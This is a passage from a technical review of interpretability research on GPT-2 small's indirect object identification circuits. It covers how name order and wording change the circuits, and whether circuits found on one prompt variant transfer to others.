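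The circuits for the two name orders must differ in their components, their connections or the directions that carry the signals. The items leave out token positions, so the same head doesn't count as a different item just because the indirect object it attends to is in a different place.

The groups separate better when circuits are represented by edges rather than nodes, and better still when the edges include singular vectors. The circuits for the two name orders therefore overlap more in which heads they use than in what those heads receive, as expected if the four S-inhibition heads send a different position signal in each order. The patching experiments give stronger evidence that this difference affects the answer, because reversing the S-inhibition outputs made the model prefer the wrong name, whereas clustering only describes the circuits.

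Franco and colleagues found a similar contrast between languages when they traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through two multilingual models. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in every language, but when described in the finest detail, the circuits grouped by language.

Wording may still affect the circuits in GPT-2 small, even though they don't cluster by wording. An earlier version of Franco and colleagues' paper gives the average circuit size for each name order and each wording. The table shows the two orders, then the two wordings whose circuits have the fewest nodes on average and the two whose circuits have the most.

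| Prompts | Nodes | Edges with singular vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABBA, all wordings | 85.5 | 201 |
| BABA, all wordings | 98.5 | 247 |
| "Then, [B] and [A] were thinking about going to the [PLACE] …" | 76.0 | 171 |
| "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" | 77.5 | 173 |
| "The [PLACE] [B] and [A] went to had a [OBJECT]. [B] gave it to" | 112.0 | 290 |
| "Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]. [B] gave it to" | 115.8 | 268 |

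The largest and smallest circuits among the wordings differ by about 40 nodes, three times the difference between the two name orders. The 95% margin of error is at most 3.5 nodes for each of these rows. Sentence length doesn't seem to explain the difference between wordings. A longer sentence has a lower threshold, which should tend to make its circuit larger, but the longest of the 15 wordings has the smallest circuit.

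So wording considerably changes the circuit's size, while name order determines which circuits resemble each other. This is possibly because some wordings add connections to a core that all wordings share, whereas reversing the names replaces part of that core. The circuit sizes are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. They also don't show whether a circuit found on one wording works on another, which would require running the circuit on both.

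Circuit size also doesn't explain why the circuits cluster by name order. ABBA circuits average 201 items and BABA circuits 247, so if every ABBA circuit were a BABA circuit with some items missing, the distance between them would be only about 0.19. By the same calculation, the difference in size between the first and third wordings in the table would give a distance of 0.41. Size alone would therefore separate some wordings more than it separates the name orders, but the tree groups circuits by name order.

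### What the clusters show about names

The names varied at random within each combination of order and wording. Both orders therefore had the same kinds of names, so the names can't have produced the ABBA and BABA clusters. The clusters also appeared even though the names varied, so changing the names does not usually change a circuit enough to hide the effect of name order.

The circuit could still differ between names. An effect of the name "Mary", for instance, would only add to the spread within each cluster, because prompts containing "Mary" appear in both orders and all 15 wordings. If a few unusual names led to a very different circuit, they would affect too few prompts to change the overall shape of the tree. Testing this would require changing one name at a time while keeping the order and wording fixed, or at least labelling the finished tree by name.

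### Other models group the same prompts differently

The IOI task itself does not require circuits to group by name order. Franco and colleagues traced the same 3,000 prompts in Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and its circuits grouped by wording instead. Even "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station" gave slightly different circuits, perhaps because the second phrase adds another "to" that the model has to distinguish from the last one. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the circuits did not group cleanly by either order or wording. The comparison with Pythia is not perfectly balanced, because the researchers traced only correct answers. The average circuit sizes imply that about 41% of Pythia's traced prompts were ABBA, compared with 50% for GPT-2 small, so Pythia presumably got more of the ABBA prompts wrong. But this imbalance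 would not explain why its circuits group by wording.

### The threshold and the MLPs

Franco and colleagues chose their threshold from the distribution of attention weights. They multiplied each weight by the number of tokens available, so that 1 means an equal share, and plotted how often each value occurs. In all three models, the curve bends at around 2.5, which separates many nearly even weights from fewer concentrated ones. They call the single rule a simplification and leave better ways of setting the threshold to future work. For the multilingual prompts, they used 1.5 instead.

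A lower threshold would add edges to a circuit because more heads would count as attending strongly enough to need an explanation, and ACC++ would have to remove more pieces before stopping. The two name orders of a given wording have the same number of tokens and therefore the same thresholds, so the rule is unlikely to have created the order clusters. It could more easily affect comparisons between wordings of different lengths.

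The other limit Franco and colleagues acknowledge is that ACC++ doesn't trace back through MLPs. If a later head reads a signal that an MLP writes, the MLP appears in the circuit, but ACC++ doesn't trace what the MLP responded to, so the circuit would miss an earlier head that acts only through that MLP. Wang and colleagues' circuit also leaves out these routes, although the model needs its MLPs for the task. Two wordings could therefore differ in how information reaches the MLPs without either kind of circuit showing it.

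## What changes inside the circuit when the name order is reversed?

When the two names swap places, the circuit uses mostly the same heads, but they receive different information. Two groups of researchers traced individual prompts to identify this information and gave similar accounts. When the subject comes first ("John and Mary"), GPT-2 small marks Mary as the second name of a pair, and the name movers attend to the name with that mark. When the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John"), that mark can't identify Mary, and both accounts describe something vaguer in its place. Neither group tested its account by changing the marks.

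### The same sentence in both orders

The first account dates from May 2024, when tracing circuits with sparse autoencoders was still new. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence starting "When Mary and John". They trained sparse autoencoders to split every attention layer's output into features. For the MLPs, they trained transcoders, a variant that predicts an MLP's output from its input.

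If the attention weights are held fixed, each feature then depends on earlier features in a simple way:

feature u = max(0, Σ_v k(v,u) · feature v)

Here k(v,u) is the strength of the connection from feature v to feature u. Ge and colleagues traced backwards from the logit for "Mary" and dropped every feature whose contribution fell below a threshold. This tracing doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token, so they also split the important attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token the head attends from and one at the token it attends to.

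The table shows the main features they found at each step.

| Token | "When John and Mary" (BABA) | "When Mary and John" (ABBA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | Consecutive Entity: the B in "A and B" | Centered Entity: first mention of an important name or object |
| Token after the first "John" | "and" | "went", with a feature for an "A and B" pair just before it |
| Second "John" | "And" Induction: "and" followed "John" last time | "And"-Connected Entities Induction: "John" came at the end of an "A and B" pair |
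| "to" | Consecutive Entity Association | Centered Entity Association |

In the BABA sentence, induction heads at the second "John" attend to "and". The resulting feature encodes that John was the name before "and", so the answer must be the name after it. At "to", the association feature uses this information to make the name movers attend to the Consecutive Entity, "Mary", which they copy.

In the ABBA sentence, the name after "and" is John, so the same route would give the wrong answer. According to Ge and colleagues, the repeated "John" suppresses the Consecutive Entity Association feature. A different association feature then makes the name movers attend to the Centered Entity. In GPT-4's description, the Centered Entity feature marks people or objects that are probably the main topic of the article.

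The two circuits share some features, according to the appendix of Ge and colleagues' paper, although Ge and colleagues write that the circuits contain completely different ones. The shared features are those for the words "John", "and" and "Mary", one for tokens that come after "John", and one that is active on prepositions and transitive verbs, where a name or object is likely to follow. The features that differ encode how the two names are arranged.

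They also report that the features come from the same heads in both orders and agree closely with the published circuit. Seven of the ten heads they list are in the published circuit (2.2, 5.5, 6.9, 7.3, 8.10, 9.6 and 9.9), and three are not (3.2, 4.1 and 7.6). The list omits all the duplicate token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads, 7.9 and 8.6.

### Why the two orders can't be mirror images

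GPT-2 small can't attend to later tokens. When it processes "Mary" in "When John and Mary", it can use the earlier "John and" to mark Mary as the second of two names. When it processes "Mary" in "When Mary and John", it can't use the "and John" that follows, so it can't mark Mary as the first of a pair. It can record only that Mary is a name and that no other name came before it.

This makes the asymmetry in the table much less surprising. It also means the Centered Entity feature could be active on the wrong person. If an earlier sentence had introduced Alice, she might be a Centered Entity too. Ge and colleagues consider this reasonable, because John could then be giving the bag to Alice.

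In the ABBA order, John is the second name and can carry the "second" mark, so the name movers could also find Mary by avoiding the marked name. This would fit the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send.

### A typical circuit for each order

Franco and colleagues started from the two clusters of circuits they had found with ACC++, one for each name order. From each cluster they chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to all the others. Each of these representatives stands for roughly 1,500 prompts:

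- **BABA order:** "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"
- **ABBA order:** "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house," followed by "Daniel gave a snack to"

In the BABA circuit, four different heads write a signal at "Kelly". A language model labelled this signal "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends from the final "to" to the second "Jack" and writes a signal with the same label at "to". The two signals match in head 9.9's query-key calculation, which raises the head's attention to "Kelly". Head 9.9 then copies the name.

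The match raises the score of "Kelly", and "Jack" loses attention only as a result. Franco and colleagues describe this as head 8.6 suppressing "Jack", but "S-inhibition" is a slightly misleading name for what the head does here. In Ge and colleagues' account of the BABA sentence, the association feature likewise makes the name movers attend to the right name rather than avoid the wrong one.

In the ABBA circuit, Franco and colleagues found more generic labels on the signals that help head 9.9 attend to "Justin". One label is "structural or sequence-completing token", and another describes tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror something earlier. It's hard to see from these labels how the model distinguishes Justin from Daniel.

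Both circuits also use a "proper noun" signal. MLPs 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 write it at the indirect object in both orders, and in the ABBA circuit head 0.8 writes it too. The final "to" has a matching signal, which raises the attention of heads 9.9 and 10.0 to the name. This helps explain why the name movers attend to names rather than to "house" or "snack". It can't explain the choice between the two names, because both are proper nouns. In the BABA circuit, the heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item also rely on MLP 0's proper noun signal to determine where they attend.

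### Comparing the signals head by head

To compare the two circuits without relying on labels, Franco and colleagues added up all the signals entering each head and scaled the sum to length one. They did this separately for destination signals, which affect the query at the token where the head works, and source signals, which affect the keys at the tokens it could attend to. The dot product of two scaled sums is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

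| Heads compared | Signals | Similarity between ABBA and BABA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 with 9.9 | Destination | Negative |
| 9.9 with 9.9 | Source | Near zero |
| 5.9 with 5.9 | Both | Almost identical |
| 3.2 (BABA) with 4.7 (ABBA) | Destination | Close match |

Many of the other heads also receive similar signals in both orders. Head 5.9, one of the weaker induction heads in the published circuit, seems to have the same function in both. Heads 3.2 and 4.7 receive similar information, so different heads may play the same role depending on the name order. Neither head is in the published circuit, although Ge and colleagues list 3.2 among the heads that record the previous token.

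Head 9.9 is the clearest case of the same head using different information. Its source similarity is near zero, as we would expect if "Kelly" and "Justin" carry unrelated marks. Its destination similarity is negative, whereas unrelated signals would give a value near zero, so some part of the signals at "to" must point in opposite directions.

The cosine similarity can be negative even when part of the signal stays the same. Suppose the BABA signals add up to 3 along one direction and 2 along another, and the ABBA signals add up to −3 and 2. The cosine similarity is (−9 + 4)/13 ≈ −0.38, although the component along the second direction hasn't changed. The sums also come from just one prompt for each name order, and the two prompts differ in names and wording too. Since the clusters didn't separate by wording, name order probably accounts for most of the difference at 9.9. Wording is a more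 plausible cause of a smaller difference, such as the one between 3.2 and 4.7.

### One direction with two signs

A simple explanation for the negative similarity is that the S-inhibition heads write along the same direction in both orders, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found such a direction and intervened on it in *Talking Heads*. They split each S-inhibition head's value and output matrices into 64 components, each able to write along only one direction, and looked for the components that head 9.9 reads most strongly. One component stood out in each head, and in head 8.6 its score was five standard deviations above the average.

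They then used 100 prompts in each name order and set the output of head 8.10 to different points along its direction. Moving the output one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whichever was the subject. Because they had overridden the output of 8.10, it could not carry information about the names in the prompt. When they patched the S-inhibition directions between closely matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and the model switched to the other name on 35% of prompts. This effect was slightly weaker than that of Makelov and colleagues' gradient direction.

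The reversal could also explain part of Ge and colleagues' result. The features of their autoencoders can't be negative, because the formula above replaces negative values with zero. If the model writes +5 along some direction in one order and −5 in the other, a sparse autoencoder needs two features to represent this, one for each sign. The Consecutive Entity Association and Centered Entity Association features might be such a pair. Comparing their directions as head 9.9 reads them would be an easy check. A cosine similarity near −1 would mean that the two features represent opposite signs of the same signal.

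However, a change of sign can't be the whole difference between the orders. Because the clustering distances ignore signs, two circuits that differed only in this way would have had a distance of zero. The labels ignore signs too. To label a signal, Franco and colleagues searched for pairs of tokens with a high value of

(destination token · p) × (source token · q)

where p is the signal's direction and q is the direction it matches best at the other token. Reversing p also reverses q, and the product stays the same. An ABBA signal exactly opposite to the "second item" signal would therefore have had the same top examples, and probably a similar label. Franco and colleagues found the "second item" route only in the BABA circuit, which suggests that the main ABBA signals lie partly along other directions.

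ACC++ may also make the ABBA circuit look more generic than it is. It credits a piece that raises the score of "Justin" by 1 in proportion to all the attention that isn't on "Justin", but it credits a piece that lowers the score of "Daniel" by 1 only in proportion to the attention on "Daniel". The calculation starts with equal attention on all 15 tokens of the prompt, so the first piece initially gets 14 times as much credit as the second. The gap narrows if "Daniel" has most of the remaining attention, but the second piece never gets more credit than the first. If the model solves ABBA prompts largely by avoiding the second name, ACC++ could therefore miss some of the signals responsible.

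### How well the two accounts agree

The two accounts agree most closely on BABA prompts. In both, the indirect object carries a signal marking it as the second name, the final "to" carries a matching signal, and a name mover head attends to the indirect object because the signals match. This agreement is fairly good evidence because the methods have little in common. Ge and colleagues trained new networks to find features, while Franco and colleagues took their directions from the model's own weights.

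Ge and colleagues think the mark depends on the word "and", whereas Franco and colleagues' label describes any parallel pair. In Kissane and colleagues' test with "alongside" instead of "and", part of the signal survived, which suggests that the mark depends only partly on "and". This evidence is indirect, because they changed the induction layers' output at the second "John" and not the mark on "Mary". The mark may also mean "last" rather than "second", since the two are the same when there are only two names. When Merullo and colleagues gave the model lists of more than two objects and moved one S-inhibition head along its direction, head 9.9 attended mainly to the first or the last object.

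On ABBA prompts the agreement is weak. "Main topic of the article" and "sequence-completing token" have little in common beyond being vague.

The evidence behind both accounts is also thin. Ge and colleagues interpreted one pair of sentences and acknowledge that their analysis may not generalise to other inputs, although their pair has the advantage of differing only in name order. Franco and colleagues interpreted just one circuit per cluster, although these representatives are typical of many more prompts. They drew the published diagrams by selecting the main signals from each circuit, with help from the language model Claude.

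Another problem is that language models wrote many of the labels. Franco and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label the two representative circuits and did not put these labels through their full scoring procedure. In that procedure, which used other language models, 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had a label that distinguished their top examples from random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive".

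The examples they print for head 8.6's "second item" signal show why. Six of the ten are computer code, with variable names such as "col1, col2", three are mathematics and one is about a pair of proteins. None contains two people's names. The label fits these examples well, and the model may use one general signal for second items. But the examples are the strongest matches in 10,000 documents, and the signal could mean something narrower when it appears more weakly in a sentence about Jack and Kelly.

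Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Ge and colleagues' autoencoders captured about 79% of the variance in attention output at layer 7 and 80% at layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, and their circuits leave out the rest. When Kissane and colleagues tested their own autoencoders on IOI, those for layers 1 to 6 kept the logit difference roughly intact, but those for layers 7 and 8 notably lowered it. The association features come from these two layers, so they are probably the least reliable part of the account.

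### How to test the accounts

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 9 activations from 2,000 IOI prompts. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the indirect object (average activation 30 to 52) and barely active when it was the subject (0 to 7). The paper treats this only as correlational evidence. Such a feature might not affect the answer and might just reflect which name the model has already chosen.

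Ge and colleagues measured contributions without changing anything in the model's run, which they consider an advantage because other heads can't compensate for a removed part. But with attention held fixed, this shows what contributed to the answer, not what the model would do without a given feature. Franco and colleagues removed and strengthened ACC++ signals, which changed IOI performance, but they don't report doing this for the "second item" signal alone.

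A direct test would keep the names and wording the same in both orders and edit the "second item" mark where head 9.9 reads it. The table gives the predictions for two versions of the account. In the first, the model attends to the marked name in BABA and avoids it in ABBA. In the second, it uses the mark only in BABA.

| Edit | Mark used in both orders | Mark used only in BABA |
| --- | --- | --- |
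| BABA: remove the mark from the indirect object | Less attention to the indirect object | Less attention to the indirect object |
| BABA: move the mark to the subject | Attention shifts to the subject | Attention shifts to the subject |
| ABBA: remove the mark from the subject | More attention to the subject | Little change |
| ABBA: move the mark to the indirect object | Attention shifts to the subject | Little change |

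If the BABA edits had no more effect than random edits of the same size, both versions would be wrong. The first measurement should be of head 9.9's attention, because backup name movers could hide the effect on the logit difference. The edits should also use values from real prompts, because an unrealistically large edit could activate a normally dormant direction, as in Makelov and colleagues' MLP patch.

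A sentence with three names would help to settle what the signal marks. In "Then, Jack, Kelly and Tom went to the garden", Kelly is the second name and Tom is the name after "and". A strong signal at "Kelly" and a weak one at "Tom" would favour Franco and colleagues' label. The opposite result would favour Ge and colleagues' Consecutive Entity. However, Tom is also the last name, so a list without "and" would be needed to rule out that the signal marks the last item.

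## Does a circuit found on one wording hold for another?

In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on one kind of IOI prompt often works on a second kind, but the circuit found on the second kind then rarely works on the first. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of seven kinds of prompt and compared them in seven pairs. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's prompts. In the remaining pair, neither did.

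Franco and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, barely grouped by wording. The two results are compatible because the 15 original wordings are close paraphrases, while most of the new prompts change more than the wording.

### Seven kinds of prompt

| Variant | Shortened example | Answer | GPT-2 small's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABBA | Mary and John went …, John gave a drink to | Mary | 98.8% |
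| BABA | John and Mary went …, John gave a drink to | Mary | 99.6% |
| Two-person | ABBA and BABA prompts pooled | Mary | not given |
| Three-person | Mary, John, and Sam went …, John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam | 60.8% |
| Filler | Mary and John went …, Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary | 68.4% |
| Passive | Mary and John went …, John was given a drink by | Mary | 94.8% |
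| Letters | Person X and Person Y went …, Person X gave a drink to Person | Y | 99.8% |

Rai and colleagues sort changes to the prompt into three groups: complexity (three people or filler), syntax (name order or passive voice) and domain (letters). They compare variants only within the same group.

Several variants change the task. The filler prompts name both people twice, so the rule of discarding every repeated name no longer gives an answer. In the passive example, Mary is the giver and John the recipient, so the answer is not an indirect object. The letter prompts end in "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" has already occurred three times. Induction heads at the last token could therefore attend to all the earlier letters, which they can't do with the names in an ordinary IOI prompt.

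### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Rai and colleagues found their circuits with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, and testing each one separately would take a run of the model per edge. EAP-IG estimates all the effects together from gradients:

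score of edge u → v = (z′ − z) · g

Here z is the output of component u on the IOI prompt, and z′ is its output on a corrupted prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "John". The vector g describes how the loss (the negative logit difference) responds to small changes in the input to v. The dot product of z′ − z and g estimates how much the loss would change if v received z′ instead of z.

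The simpler method, EAP, measures g only on the original prompt. If the loss is flat there, an important edge gets a score near zero. EAP-IG instead averages g over several points on a straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted and original prompts.

For each variant, Rai and colleagues averaged the scores over 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges, about 1,600. They then tested the circuit on another 200 prompts, with every other edge carrying its value from the corrupted prompt. Their version of faithfulness subtracts a baseline, which is the logit difference with no edges kept:

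faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it does no better than the baseline.

EAP-IG is not especially good at this task. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on patching each edge directly soon passed 0.8. Rai and colleagues' seven EAP-IG circuits scored between 0.52 and 0.85 on the kind of prompt each was found on. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small with a direct ablation method scored between 0.87 and 1.06.

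### The transfer test

To test whether a circuit transfers, Rai and colleagues ran it on another variant's test prompts and compared it with the circuit found on that variant:

shortfall = score of the variant's own circuit − score of the transferred circuit

They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To set a variant's floor, they drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's score differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. For each transfer, they used the larger of the two variants' floors. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the floors ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

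The table gives the shortfalls, calculated from the published scores. With EAP-IG, every transfer with a shortfall of 0.05 or less counted as a success, and every transfer with a shortfall of 0.13 or more counted as a failure.

| A | B | EAP-IG: A's circuit on B | EAP-IG: B's circuit on A | Direct ablation: A's on B | Direct ablation: B's on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person | Three-person | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
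| Two-person | Filler | −0.05 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three-person | Filler | −0.16 | 0.19 | not given | not given |
| ABBA | BABA | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| ABBA | Passive | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BABA | Passive | −0.33 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Two-person | Letters | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The noise floor is probably too low, because it accounts only for the choice of test prompts. A different set of 600 discovery prompts would also have given a somewhat different circuit. When Rai and colleagues found a circuit on each half of one variant's prompts, the two edge sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58. The smaller failures in the table are therefore less certain than the larger ones.

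The two-person set is supposed to pool both name orders, but all seven EAP-IG circuits have scores on it within 0.03 of their BABA scores, even when their ABBA scores are far lower. BABA prompts seem to dominate the set, so the two-person rows mostly compare other variants with BABA.

### What a one-way transfer can mean

According to Rai and colleagues, a one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two are different but partly overlap. The three-person circuit seems to include the two-person one. With both methods, it works on two-person prompts, while the two-person circuit does not work on three-person prompts. This fits with inclusion because a circuit that can rule out two people should also be able to rule out one.

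Hanna and colleagues also found one-way transfer between different tasks. A circuit for naming the category of a thing had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming the country of a capital city, but the capital city circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on naming categories. They suggest that the category circuit did better because it was much larger. Size can't explain the IOI results, because all of Rai and colleagues' circuits have the same number of edges.

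A transfer can also succeed just because the target's own circuit is poor. The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on passive prompts, while the circuit found on passive prompts scores only 0.52. Five of the six successful EAP-IG transfers are to a variant whose own circuit scores below 0.6, a score that is easy to match. Direct ablation gives a fairer comparison because every circuit does well on the prompts it was found on.

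With direct ablation, the difference between two-person and filler prompts disappears. BABA and passive circuits also become almost interchangeable, so the change from active to passive seems to matter little in itself. ABBA and passive circuits now each fail on the other's prompts, which may be mostly due to name order if many of the passive prompts name the subject first.

ABBA and BABA prompts still differ. The ABBA circuit does badly on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit does slightly better on ABBA prompts than the ABBA circuit does. Franco and colleagues' BABA circuits were larger on average than their ABBA circuits, so BABA prompts may need most of the connections that ABBA prompts need, plus some others.

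However, those connections may carry different information. The S-inhibition heads send opposite position signals along the same connections, and the transfer test would not detect this.

Transfer fails most clearly between the letter and two-person variants, where neither circuit transfers to the other variant with either method. The same pair failed in both directions in the two larger models that Rai and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 small, the letter and two-person circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 0.30. The averages for the complexity and syntax variants are 0.54 and 0.57, barely below the 0.58 for two halves of one variant. But letter prompts change both the names and the last token, so this result does not show that replacing "Mary" with another first name would matter.

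### Grouping the prompts without labels

Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by their individual EAP-IG scores, without giving the clustering method each prompt's variant. They set the number of groups to match the number of variants.

In GPT-2 small, prompts with names separated perfectly from prompts with letters. All 99 three-person prompts formed their own group, while 70 of the 99 two-person prompts and 90 of the 99 filler prompts fell into their main groups. Among the syntax variants, most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another, but the passive prompts were spread across all three groups.

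This supports Franco and colleagues' finding about name order with a quite different method. In both larger models, ABBA and BABA prompts fell into the same group, so EAP-IG does not produce the split by name order in every model.

### One circuit can combine two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when researchers pool prompts that use different circuits. They mixed IOI prompts with prompts from a clearly different task, sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model has to supply the next one. They kept the total at 600 prompts. The table gives the EAP-IG results for GPT-2 small.

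| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, even though each of those separate circuits does badly on the other task. About 27% of the mixed circuit's edges appear in both separate circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence completion circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit looks like a combination of the two rather than a third mechanism that solves both tasks. Direct ablation gave a similar result, with the mixed circuit scoring 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

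The effect did not appear in two of the nine mixtures that Rai and colleagues tested with plain EAP on the larger models. But it is common enough that high faithfulness on a mixed dataset can't be taken as evidence of a single mechanism.

The published IOI circuit also comes from a mixture of prompts, so it could combine one mechanism for ABBA prompts with another for BABA prompts and still recover 87% of the model's logit difference.

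A circuit found on a mixture of wordings might lack a mechanism that only one of them uses. When IOI prompts were mixed with sequence completion prompts and made up 30% of the total, the resulting circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated IOI circuit. At 40%, it matched the dedicated circuit's score. Each wording makes up only about 7% of the prompts in Wang and colleagues' data, while each name order makes up about half.

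Finding a circuit on each part separately and comparing them is a better check, if the circuits are specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components often aren't task-specific. Removing another task's circuit lowered a model's accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. If a circuit works on nearly everything, its success on a second wording is weak evidence about that wording. The IOI edge circuit scored low on sequence completion, so its successful transfers are more informative.

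### The same role at different tokens

The same role can fall at different token positions in different prompts. This led Wang and colleagues to average each template separately, and it is also a problem for automatic circuit discovery. Token 13 is the repeated name in "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", but it is "a" in "Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to".

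Most automatic methods avoid the problem by ignoring position. They add up an edge's effects over all tokens, then either keep the edge at every token or remove it entirely. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors this causes. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

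Both errors affected which edges ranked highest on IOI in GPT-2 small. The rankings with and without cancellation differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was run on different subsets of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Wang and colleagues assigned roles such as IO and S2 to single tokens by hand. Haklay and colleagues extend this to the whole prompt with an ordered list of spans, which they call a schema. For ABBA prompts, the spans are the opening word or words, IO, "and", S1, the token after S1, the rest of the first action, S2, the second action and the final "to". A span can contain any number of tokens, so "to the store," and "a long argument, and afterwards" can fill the same slot.

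Their method then finds a circuit in three steps:

1. Score each edge at each token, including the connections through which an attention head moves information between tokens.
2. Add up the scores within each pair of spans, and average over prompts.
3. Build one circuit from the spans, and translate it back into tokens for each prompt.

On IOI, position-aware circuits could be much smaller than circuits that ignored position and still give the same answer as GPT-2 small. When the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also given information about which tokens mattered most to GPT-2, the schemas it wrote did about as well as those written by people.

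One schema covers all 15 original wordings, but Haklay and colleagues needed separate schemas for the ABBA and BABA name orders. Their method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so the need for two schemas is not a finding about the model. They could have avoided it by putting IO and S1 into a single span, but that would have mixed the signals from the two names.

Haklay and colleagues' results suggest that the original wordings have a lot in common, because a small circuit tied to particular roles is less able to combine 15 separate mechanisms than one with 1,600 edges included at every token. However, they pooled the wordings both to find and to test their circuits, so they did not test whether a circuit found on one wording works on another.

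### Why the original wordings look so similar

All 15 original wordings join two names with "and", repeat one of the names and end in "to", so each head can have the same function in every wording. The clearest transfer failures came from variants that break this pattern by adding a person, changing the name order, or replacing both the names and the last token. The passive prompts are the closest to a simple rewording, and their circuit is almost interchangeable with the BABA circuit under direct ablation.

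Ordinary IOI prompts also seem to share a core set of edges. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits for individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. For one randomly chosen prompt, they compared seven 500-edge circuits: one averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts, one from the prompt itself and five from other IOI prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, far more than expected by chance. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the prompt itself.

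Wu and Barez give an example in which EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit on one prompt, even though circuits found on other IOI prompts worked on it. They attribute such failures to noisy gradients and to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how edges act together. If two wordings give different circuits, the difference may therefore come partly from the method used to find them.

None of these experiments finds a circuit on one original wording and runs it on another. A direct test would keep the name order fixed, find a circuit on 14 of the wordings and run it on the fifteenth. Estimating the noise floor should involve finding the circuit several times on different prompts, as well as resampling the test prompts. If the wordings share a circuit within each name order, the gap in performance between this circuit and one found on the fifteenth wording should be no larger than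 the gap between two circuits found on different prompts with the same wording.

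## Does it matter which names are used?

GPT-2 small does worse with some names than with others, but there is little evidence that it uses different circuits for different names. Researchers studied name order by reversing it and then patching or tracing the result. To study the names themselves, they have mostly looked at prompts that the model gets wrong, or on which the model and the published circuit give different outputs, and they have seldom sorted those prompts by name.

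### Why the names should be interchangeable

In the published account, a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the earlier heads only need to detect that a name is repeated. The name movers passed Wang and colleagues' copying test more than 95% of the time. Replacing "Mary and John" with "Erica and Justin" should therefore change little except the token signal, which carries the repeated name itself.

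A name mover attends to a name and copies it, but the copying test covers only the second step. It measured what the head would write if it put all its attention on a name. It did not measure whether the head attends to "Katie" as readily as to "Mary".

Even if the circuit treated all names alike, GPT-2 small would give some names higher logits than others, because it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the prompt. This amount, called a bias, is larger for common words. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for studying models like GPT-2, lists it as 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary". The bias therefore raises the logit difference by 1.30 when John is the right answer and lowers it by the same amount when Mary is.

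TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* gives the logit difference for four sentences, each in two versions with a different person as the giver:

| Names, in order | Second name is the answer (BABA) | First name is the answer (ABBA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary | 3.34 | 3.20 |
| Tom and James | 3.80 | 2.71 |
| Dan and Sid | 5.28 | 1.72 |
| Martin and Amy | 5.77 | 2.60 |

The gap between "Sid" and "Dan" can't be attributed to names alone, because changing the giver also changes the name order, and the BABA version scores higher for all four pairs. John and Mary's two scores are almost equal, but without the fixed bias they would be 4.63 and 1.91, a gap similar to the others. Averaging the two versions cancels the bias, which is one reason the demo uses both.

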